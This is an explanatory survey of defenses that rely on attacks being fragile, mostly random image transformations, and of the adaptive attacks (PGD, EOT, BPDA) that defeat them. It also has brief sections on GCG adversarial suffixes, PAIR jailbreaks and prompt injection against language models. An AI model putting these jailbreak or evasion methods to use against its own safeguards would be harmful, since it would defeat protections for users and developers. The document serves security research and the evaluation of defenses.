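# Defenses that rely on attacks being fragile, and how adaptive attackers overcome them

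## Optimized attacks and the idea of defending by disturbing them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories) puts it in the wrong category. Attackers usually find these changes by running a search that repeatedly adjusts the input to raise a score, and the result is called an optimized attack. Language models are vulnerable to similar searches, which adjust a prompt instead of a picture.

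Many optimized attacks are fragile, meaning that they stop working if the input is then changed slightly, for instance by cropping the image or altering a few characters of the prompt. Researchers have built many defenses that use this fragility by disturbing every input before it reaches the model. The aim is to break any attack while keeping ordinary inputs usable. However, some attacks still work after the disturbance, and an attacker who knows about the defense can search for one.

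### How a search finds an adversarial image

A classifier gives each category a probability. Its developers train it to reduce a loss, a number that is low when the right category gets a high probability and high when it does not. They compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each of the model's internal weights changed slightly, and then adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

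Without a limit on the change, the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could substitute a different picture. The usual limit, written ε, caps how far any single pixel value may move. On a scale from 0 to 1, many tests use ε = 0.031, which is 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. This limit is an imperfect convention. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is invisible to a person but counts as a large change in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They still use the limits because they are well defined, and because a defense that fails under them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

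*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes can fool a classifier. Take a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each shift is small, but a color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and their effects all add up in the same direction. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow et al. argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. In their example, a change of 0.007 per pixel value, about the smallest step that an image file can record, made a well-known classifier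 label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

That attack took a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for a stronger version that takes many small ones, projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Run the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
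3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Where a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit, and return to step 2.

One round of PGD is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where x is the image, y the correct label, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and α the step size, and Π pulls the result back within the allowed limit. An attack may run for a thousand rounds or more. When Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were tightly clustered, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has remained the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

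### The same idea applied to language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with weapons. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read for a user, such as a web page or an email, and so diverts it from the user's task. The attack therefore defeats the user's intentions rather than the developer's. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this indirect route and traced it to the way retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

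Searching over text is harder than searching over pixels because a pixel's value can change slightly, while a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model takes as its unit) can only be replaced with another token. Automatic searches against chat models therefore had little success until *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG produces an adversarial suffix, an optimized and often gibberish string that the attacker adds to the end of a request. The search uses the model's gradient to choose among token replacements and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely, so it needs access to the model's weights. However, the resulting suffixes can also work on other models. Suffixes optimized on small open models worked in up to 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4,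 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. Newer models have long since superseded all of these.

A few months later, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced an attack that uses no gradients in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), one language model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, an automatic judge scores the answer, and the first model revises the prompt. This produces semantic jailbreaks, which are fluent prompts that work through their meaning and framing rather than through particular characters. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, an open chat model, and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Its successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average, compared with about 256,000 for GCG.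 Semantic jailbreaks can also be harder to disrupt by scrambling characters, since a persuasive story can survive a few typing errors that would ruin a string of gibberish.

### What a success rate depends on

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. It depends on the whole test, including what counts as success, and not only on the defense. Zou and colleagues reported 99 successes in 100 for GCG against Vicuna. Chao and colleagues, using different requests and a different judge, measured 56%. They chose their judge for its low rate of false alarms, and it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators recognized.

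The attacker's access matters at least as much. In the white-box setting, the attacker can see the model's weights and the defense. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which sometimes include the model's scores for the alternatives it did not choose. In an intermediate setting that will come up often, the attacker knows the model perfectly but does not know it is defended.

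Security engineers distrust results from that middle setting. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the protection works and to keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh random choices as such a secret. For example, an attacker may know that a system crops every photograph at random without knowing where the next crop will fall.

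Measured robustness also depends on the attack budget, which limits the size of the change, the number of queries and the computing time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust of the tested models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest query budget. Each figure applies only to the budget used in the test. Researchers call the full set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates directly across threat models.

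The most important distinction in what follows is between a static test and an adaptive attack. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made before the defense or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two on a range of prompt-injection defenses around one small model. On average, the most successful static attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some of the defenses that looked best in the static test let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. The gap can be far wider. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

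### The fragility argument

The reasoning behind defenses that disturb their inputs rests on three premises. A change to the input can defend a model because

1. attacks break under the change,
2. ordinary inputs do not, and
3. an attacker who knows of the change cannot find an attack that survives it.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) had nearly the same three aims in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*: to remove the attacker's changes from an image, to keep enough of the image for correct classification, and to stay effective when the attacker has information about the defense. One of their defenses was to crop the image.

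Cropping and enlarging an image that was altered to fool a classifier can make the classifier get it right again. The attacker fitted the alteration to particular positions in the frame, and cropping and enlarging changes its position and scale. Guo and colleagues automated this with a system that cut 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels out of each 224-by-224 image, enlarged them to full size, ran the classifier on each and averaged the answers. Four established attacks had fooled the undefended classifier on nearly every image. With the crops, it was right on 40 to 60% of the attacked images, compared with 76% of unaltered images.

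This is good evidence that existing attacks break under cropping. It doesn't show whether an informed attacker could do better, because the attacker in this experiment knew the model but not the defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested an attacker who knew both. They got past the cropping by optimizing for the average effect over many random crops, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). With EOT and related methods, they reduced accuracy under the strongest of the defense paper's transformations to 0%. Even so, SmoothLLM, a defense from 2023, applies the same argument to prompts, using random character changes instead of crops.

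### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that attacks are "fragile" can have three very different strengths, which are easy to confuse. The weakest version is that one particular attack is fragile, such as when cropping a doctored photograph restores the right answer. A stronger version is that attacks found by a particular method are fragile, so that if we run PGD on a thousand photographs and crop them all, cropping restores the right answer for most of them. The strongest is that every attack within the budget is fragile, no matter who finds it or how.

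Let δ be a change to the image that the limit allows, and let p(δ) be the probability that the classifier still answers correctly after a random crop of the changed image. A single attack is fragile if p(δ) is high for that particular δ. An attack method is fragile if p(δ) is high for the typical δ it returns. The claim about the whole budget is that p(δ) is high even for the worst allowed δ, the one that minimizes p.

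PGD, run on the undefended model, looks for changes that raise the loss on the uncropped image. It doesn't take cropping into account, so it doesn't search for changes that lower p, the probability that the model classifies the randomly cropped image correctly. Even if p is high on average for the changes PGD finds, it could still be low for others. An attacker who learns of the cropping can include it in the loss and search for a low p directly. The old success rates are then uninformative because they were measured with an attack that the attacker no longer uses.

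Larger samples help less than one might expect. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion, so that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker doesn't have to sample at random and needs to find the fault only once. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, since one working attack defeats a defense, whereas the defender has to show that none can succeed. A defense is therefore secure only if the claim about the whole budget holds. In that case the choice of attack method doesn't matter, because every method returns something within the budget. Otherwise, a sturdy attack exists, and evidence about other attacks offers no protection against it.

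Requiring that no sturdy attacks exist may ask too much of a defense against adversarial examples. Cryptographers accept that keys to their ciphers exist because nobody can find them in any feasible time. A defense could likewise allow sturdy attacks to exist, provided that the attacker's budget includes computing time and no attacker can find such an attack within it. But the search must be infeasible in the same sense as the search for a cipher's key. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense does not meet this standard if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

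## Why optimized attacks are fragile and how attackers make them sturdy

Whether a sturdy attack exists within the budget depends on the shape of the regions where the model misclassifies images. An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into regions, each assigned to one category, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. An attack moves the point across a boundary, and it is sturdy if the point usually stays on the wrong side after a random disturbance moves it again.

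### Flat boundaries and small pockets

Many searches look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so they stop just past the boundary. Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 0.5 from the original image. The defender adds Gaussian noise, which means random values from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every coordinate. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference. Only the part of the noise at right angles to it counts, and that part also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. If an attack of size s heads straight for the boundary, it survives with probability

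Φ((s − 0.5) / 0.25),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve falls below z. An attack barely larger than 0.5 survives about half the noise draws, and one of size 0.91 survives 95% of them. Meanwhile, the noise pushes the unaltered image over the boundary in only about 2% of draws. A defender who tested minimal attacks would see many of them break and almost no harm to ordinary images. An attacker with a budget of 0.91 could get past the noise simply by going further in the same direction.

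Noise breaks an attack more easily if the wrong answers fill only a small pocket surrounded by right ones. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Noise of 0.25 in each of them moves the image by about 0.25 × √3072, or 13.9, and this distance hardly varies from draw to draw. If the pocket is a ball of radius 1, the noise almost always carries the image out of it. The same noise typically moved the image only 0.25 toward or away from the flat boundary, because nearly all of the movement ran parallel to it. Whether an attack breaks therefore depends on both the size of the noise and how far the region of wrong answers extends in the directions the noise moves the image.

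Optimization can't make an attack sturdy inside a thin pocket of wrong answers. The attacker has to find a thicker region, and fragility protects the model only if no such region lies within the attacker's budget. An ordinary search won't show whether one exists, because it isn't designed to pass over a nearby pocket for a thicker region further away.

Experiments on real classifiers are consistent with this. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger blank frame. Two many-step attacks that look for the smallest change needed to fool a classifier had each reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, to 0% on images it originally classified correctly. Random resizing and padding restored accuracy to 97% against one attack and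 98% against the other. Even enlarging the image from 330 to 331 pixels a side broke nearly all of these attacks.

The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues uses its whole allowance instead of stopping at the boundary. At the largest allowance that Xie and colleagues tried, it fooled the undefended classifier on only 67% of images, but it fooled the defended one on 48%. They attributed the greater fragility of attacks found by long searches to overfitting, in which the search adapts its changes to the details of one network. Stopping just past the boundary could produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes, but both result from how the search chooses its attacks.

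### The dispute over stop signs

Even without a defender altering the image, a sign looks different to a camera as a car approaches, because the distance and angle change. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes make adversarial signs mostly harmless. They took photographs of 100 stop signs and made three altered versions of each, designed to stop YOLO, an object detector (a model that locates and names the objects in a scene), from finding the sign. They then printed the signs and photographed the printouts from 0.5 and 1.5 meters.

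Their main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that no longer worked in the new photograph. Between 0.5 and 1.5 meters, it rose from 32% to 86% for a many-step attack and from 51% to 93% for another search method. In a second experiment, they attached poster-sized printouts to a real stop sign and drove toward it with the detector running. The detector labeled one altered sign a "sports ball" in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would therefore still stop.

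The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 meters the detector found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs, so the destruction rates at that distance are based on a minority of the signs. Greater distance also didn't always weaken the attacks. When Lu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier with the single-step method, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 meters to 22% at 1.5 meters. They suggested that the patterns in this case were coarser and so easier to make out from far away. Most importantly, none of the attacks took distance or angle into account, so the experiment was a static test. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this gap and asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

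Within about a week, Athalye (2017) answered with *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post published by OpenAI. He first confirmed the fragility. He altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labeled it a desktop computer, but when he enlarged the picture by a factor of only 1.002, the classifier labeled it a cat again. He then searched for a change that would fool the classifier across many random enlargements, and the resulting picture worked at every scale he had aimed for. When he added random rotations, shifts and noise to the search, the resulting pictures fooled the classifier under those changes too.

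Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this method into EOT and applied it to 3D objects. They first tested it on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. Under random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, noise and brightness changes, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They then altered only the surface coloring of ten 3D computer models, with 20 different wrong labels as targets for each. From random simulated viewpoints, the classifier gave the target label 83.4% of the time, although the rate was much lower for some objects.

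Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball. With ordinary coloring, the classifier recognized both objects reliably. With altered coloring, and over 100 photographs of each object from many sides, the results were:

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (chosen label: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (chosen label: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

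Many of the turtle's other wrong labels were close to the target label, "rifle", with "revolver" and "holster" being common.

A single printed turtle is enough to answer Lu and colleagues' question of whether such examples could exist at all, even though the evidence came from only two printed objects and the attackers had the classifier's weights. It was still unclear whether the result carried over to detectors, which must also locate objects in the scene. In December 2017, three of the four researchers behind the stop-sign experiments addressed this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They reported patterns that fooled YOLO and a second standard detector across whole video sequences, and they also made physical versions. The changes had to be large.

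The argument about voting over frames remained. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from frame to frame makes self-driving systems harder to attack, but that carefully designed attacks still fool the detectors reliably. Eight years after the dispute began, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still described adversarial examples as a huge risk for the field.

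### Expectation over transformation

An ordinary attack raises the loss L(x′, y) on a single altered image x′ with correct label y. Now suppose that a camera or a defense first applies a random transformation t, and that the attacker knows only the distribution T from which t comes. The sensible aim is then to maximize the average loss,

J(x′) = E[L(t(x′), y)], with t drawn from T,

while keeping x′ within the allowed distance of the original. To steer toward a particular wrong label, as with the turtle, the attacker maximizes the average log-probability of that label instead.

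A gradient search needs the gradient of J. If T contains N equally likely transformations, J is a sum of N losses divided by N. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇J(x′) = (1/N) · [∇L(t₁(x′), y) + … + ∇L(t_N(x′), y)].

The same exchange works for continuous ranges such as "any angle up to 30 degrees", so in general the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. Computing all N terms may be out of the question, but the attacker can estimate their average from a random sample, much as a pollster estimates the opinion of a country. Each round of the search then runs as follows:

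1. Draw m fresh transformations from T.
2. Apply each of them to the current image and run the classifier on the results.
3. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image, working backward through the classifier and then the transformation.
4. Average the m gradients.
5. Take a PGD step along the averaged gradient, and start again.

The sampling error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, regardless of N. The difficulty for the attacker depends on how much the gradients differ from one transformation to the next. A defense with a million transformations that give similar gradients is easier to attack than one with fifty that give conflicting gradients.

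Attackers can work backward through the transformation only if it has a usable gradient, as rotation, scaling and added noise do. For the solid objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used the fact that, from a fixed viewpoint, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern, plus a constant. They modified a 3D renderer to output those weights and recomputed them for every new pose. If a transformation has no usable gradient, attackers can replace it with a smooth approximation (BPDA).

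EOT changes where the search ends up. In the flat-boundary example, a search for the smallest change stops at a distance just over 0.5. The average loss over noisy copies is still rising there, because each further step puts more copies on the wrong side, so the EOT search continues toward 0.91 and beyond until it reaches its limit. A small pocket barely affects the average, since almost every noisy copy falls outside it.

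Making an attack sturdier generally requires a larger change to the input. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that attacks needed larger changes to survive rot, shifts and scaling together than to survive rotations alone, and that solid objects generally needed larger changes than flat pictures. Some of their alterations are plainly visible. EOT can also fail if the limit on the change is too tight or the transformations are too destructive. In their extreme example, the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, and no attack survives. This also destroys the picture, so a defender who needs ordinary inputs to remain usable has to choose much less destructive transformations.

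### Random defenses against an informed attacker

Xie and colleagues' defense, which randomly resized and padded each image, was a serious candidate for practical use. It needed no retraining and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 2.7 percentage points. Combined with a classifier trained on adversarial examples, it came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition. For each image, it chose at random from 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would optimize against all of these combinations, but they dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible", writing that it would take extremely long and might never converge.

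The defenders tested an attack on 21 fixed patterns instead. The crude single-step attack lowered Inception-v3's accuracy the most, to 32.8%, while the many-step attacks on the same patterns left it at 63% and 81%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that the attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns. When they drew fresh patterns in every round, as in EOT, accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of cases. Their limit on the change to the image was 0.031, slightly tighter than the limit in the test that produced 32.8%.

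The 12,528 patterns are the same picture at slightly different sizes and positions, and the same network processes all of them. A change that works on a good sample therefore usually works on the rest, so it was a mistake to treat the patterns as separate obstacles. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) later fooled the same defense on every test image with 200 gradient computations per image, so each search encountered fewer than 2% of the possible patterns.

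Randomness inside the network was no harder to overcome. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its developers had tested it only with attacks that took one step along one random gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged 10 gradient samples at each step and fixed a numerical fault that made some gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, accuracy fell to 9% with a limit of 0.015 and to 0% with a limit of 0.031.

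A randomized defense may classify the same image differently each time, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also applied a strict criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the model got the altered image wrong 10 times out of 10. An image that fools the model with probability q on each independent try meets this criterion with probability q¹⁰, which is 0.1% for an attack that works half the time and 60% for one that works 95% of the time. This rules out attacks that succeed only on a lucky draw. Even under this criterion, the attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 0.0% with random resizing and padding, and to below 10% with activation pruning.

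Real attackers may face an easier test. If an attacker can submit the same image ten times and needs only one wrong answer, an attack that works on half the random draws will succeed 99.9% of the time. Other defenses average their answers over many random transformations, so their answers vary less. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that such a defense approaches a single fixed answer for each image as the number of samples grows. A fair test must therefore estimate that average from enough samples before counting an attack as successful. Researchers commonly used 10 to 30 samples per attack step, and sometimes only one to judge the result.

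### The barrage of random transforms

After EOT had defeated defenses that used one or two kinds of random change, some researchers tried many more. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak transformations. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, color changes and denoising among the groups of transformations they used. The system picks several at random, applies them in random order and randomizes the strength of each. Mucsányi and colleagues, who describe the barrage as a reply to EOT, give the number of possible sequences as n!/(n − k)! for k transformations out of n. Choosing 10 out of 25 gives about 12 trillion sequences, not counting the random strengths.

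*Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, NVIDIA's own paper on the defense, reports that the team could always defeat each transformation when it was used alone. With ten applied at once, the defended classifier was right on 36% of attacked images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The same network without the defense scored 0%. The advertised 24-fold improvement compares the 36% with the 1.5% that another network achieved after training on adversarial examples, so much of it comes from a very low baseline. The transformations also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 76% to 65%.

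The team also pointed to the computing time its attacks had used, almost a year on NVIDIA's DGX machines, and compared the defense to cryptography. But that figure applies only to those attacks, and outsiders had barely begun to look for ones that need less computing. The team wrote that it would be foolish to expect perfection and that it looked forward to new attacks.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) re-examined the barrage defense of Raff and colleagues. It used a rebuilt version, because the developers could not release their code, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, so its figures are not a direct retest of the 36%. The results do expose a weakness in how Raff and colleagues had attacked their own defense. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the original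 attack had relied on small neural networks trained to imitate them.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured 52% accuracy under attack with these imitations. When they ignored the transformations while computing gradients, accuracy fell to 36%, so using the imitations had made the attack weaker. When they used exact gradients wherever these existed, accuracy fell to 25%. One reason the imitations worked poorly is that each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, whereas cropping and enlarging a picture moves its contents much further. The attack also had to work backward through a chain of transformations, and a single bad imitation could spoil the gradient for all of them.

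They then built a stronger version of the defense to give the idea its best chance. They used only transformations with exact gradients and tuned their strengths for robustness with an automatic search. Their improved attack reduced the defense's accuracy on Imagenette from 89% to 6.3%. Standard EOT reduced it only to 70.8%, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defense look successful.

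The difference came from how much the gradients varied between draws. For well-behaved problems, a search that follows noisy gradients has an error of order 1/T + σ/√T after T rounds, where σ measures the spread of the gradients, so a large σ slows the search. Standard EOT computes a loss for every draw and then averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the network's raw category scores over the draws and computed one simple loss from the result, whose gradients varied less. They also gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that tend to carry over between models, and they used momentum, which averages over rounds by carrying part of each step's direction into the following steps. Without momentum, their attack lowered the model's accuracy only to 51%. With the momentum method but without their loss, it lowered accuracy to 23%.

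An attack can thus follow the EOT recipe and still make a defense look much stronger than it is. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, did even worse here and left accuracy at 85.5%. It usually stops modifying an image after the model's first misclassification. Against a randomized model, that misclassification may be luck, and the search ends while the image is still close to the decision boundary.

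The barrage did make attacks slower. Ten rounds of PGD come close to the best known result against an ordinary classifier, but the improved attack on the barrage needed more than a thousand rounds before its results leveled off. The barrage also gave some protection on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the strongest attack was 29.9%, compared with zero for an undefended network. But Mądry and colleagues' method, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples and uses no randomness, kept 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had already concluded that randomness rarely helps a defense that has no principled reason for including it.

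### Why random preprocessing has limits

Gao and colleagues asked whether attackers had needed EOT against the earlier random defenses. They repeated published attacks on five of these defenses, still running each attack through the defense but with only one random draw per step. Success rates ranged from 96.1% to 100%. Against activation pruning, the attack succeeded with 500 gradient computations instead of the original 5,000. This works because a search with many small steps uses a new random draw at each step, so the sum of its steps already averages over draws.

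Sampling several draws per round helps only when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1. With the total fixed at 1,000 gradient computations, ten draws per round raised the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen label from 34.8% to 40.3%.

Increasing the randomness creates a different problem, because strong transformations also cause errors on ordinary images. Developers deal with this by training the model on transformed images until it gives the same answers with and without the transformation, a property Gao and colleagues call invariance. But a transformation that never changes the model's answers can't break an attack any more than it can harm ordinary inputs, so the first two premises of the fragility argument are in tension.

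They illustrate the conflict with a model that has a single input number. Inputs from one class follow a bell curve centered on −1, inputs from the other a bell curve centered on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended model answers according to the sign of the number, and the attacker may shift the number by up to ε. The defense adds random noise with an average of 1. At first, the model still places its boundary at zero. Retraining moves the boundary to 1, to allow for the average shift. In a final version, the retrained model takes a majority vote over many noisy copies. For ε = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these values:

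| Model | Right on ordinary inputs | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, after retraining | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share in the last column. By that measure, the noise helps at first, but the benefit shrinks to nothing as retraining and voting restore ordinary accuracy. The middle columns show that the noise does not increase the share of inputs that the model gets right under attack at any stage. Robust accuracy appears to improve because the noise makes the model misclassify many vulnerable inputs before they are attacked, and the measure excludes inputs that the model already gets wrong.

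Gao and colleagues proved that the trade-off holds more generally under the assumptions of this setting. They also looked for it in real networks, applying up to six of the barrage's transformations to Imagenette images. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised ordinary accuracy above 90%, and attack success rates rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise, attacks aiming at a chosen label almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded far more often afterward.

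This argument has a gap, because a model trained to be invariant on ordinary images is not necessarily as invariant on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest that future defenses should aim for this difference. Their one-number example also has no small pockets of wrong answers. Voting over noisy copies can eliminate such a pocket, because most copies land outside it, but changes nothing when the boundary is flat. Eliminating pockets is a real gain in robustness, and for Gaussian noise one can calculate a certified radius within which the vote cannot change.

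Random preprocessing also hampers attackers who can make only a few queries or who don't know which transformations the system uses. Gao and colleagues caution that such an attacker may be able to infer the transformations from the system's behavior and then average over them on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the same concern about a deployed security product. There are a limited number of common ways to preprocess an input, so attackers can often guess roughly which one a system uses. The paper's proposed defense instead encrypts each file with a secret key before the model classifies it.

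## Image defenses that hide the gradient

The random defenses that EOT broke left the adversarial examples in place and only made the gradient too erratic for an ordinary search to find them. A defense can also hide adversarial examples without randomness. In an example adapted from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, an otherwise unprotected classifier rounds its final category scores to the tenth decimal place. The rounding almost never changes an answer, so nearly every adversarial example still works. But a tiny change to a pixel now either leaves the rounded scores unchanged or makes them jump, so the gradient is zero or undefined. PGD relies on the gradient, so it finds almost no attacks. An attacker could delete the rounding step, or estimate the slope by comparing the scores at two points further apart.

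Athalye and colleagues named this effect obfuscated gradients: the defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can mislead even careful defenders. They may run their attack on the defended model, with full knowledge of the defense, and see it fail. The test looks adaptive, but the failure only shows that this search got stuck. Gradients can become useless in three ways:

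- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defense includes a step without a usable derivative or one that causes numerical errors. JPEG compression, which rounds numbers, is an example.
- **Stochastic gradients** change with every random draw, as in Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. Working backward through a chain multiplies the effects of all its stages, so if each of 50 stages halves the signal, almost nothing is left at the end. PixelDefend, which repairs an image with many passes through a neural network, has this problem.

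EOT deals with stochastic gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed other methods for the remaining two.

### Real compression forward, the identity backward

JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. The rounding discards faint detail, which may include an attacker's changes. Write g for the compression and f for the classifier's loss on the compressed image. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

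∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x)),

where J(x) is the table of derivatives that records how each output pixel of the compression responds to each input pixel. Because of the rounding, J(x) is zero almost everywhere, and the whole product is zero with it. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces J(x) with the identity, which is the table for a function that returns its input unchanged. Each round of the search then has five steps:

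1. Compress the current altered image with the real JPEG algorithm.
2. Run the classifier on the compressed image and compute the loss.
3. Work backward through the classifier to get the gradient with respect to the compressed image's pixels.
4. Use that gradient as if it belonged to the uncompressed image.
5. Take a PGD step on the uncompressed image, and start again.

Rounding a single number illustrates why BPDA works. Suppose a preprocessor rounds its input to the nearest tenth, and the loss rises with the rounded number. At 0.42 the output is 0.4, and a tiny change to the input doesn't affect it, so the true derivative is zero. BPDA treats the output as if it moved with the input, so the search keeps increasing the input. Once the input passes 0.45, the output jumps to 0.5 and the loss rises. The slope BPDA uses is wrong at nearly every point, but it gives the right direction over any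 distance longer than a rounding step, because the output rises at the same average rate as the input.

The method therefore needs g(x) to be close to x. Most preprocessors satisfy this because their designers want ordinary pictures to remain recognizable, so the attacker benefits from the second premise of the fragility argument. Each step is less accurate than with a true gradient, and the search often needs more steps. If the preprocessor is also random, the attacker can combine BPDA with EOT.

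The forward pass has to use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. With the real defense in the forward pass, the search at least computes each gradient at the image the classifier receives.

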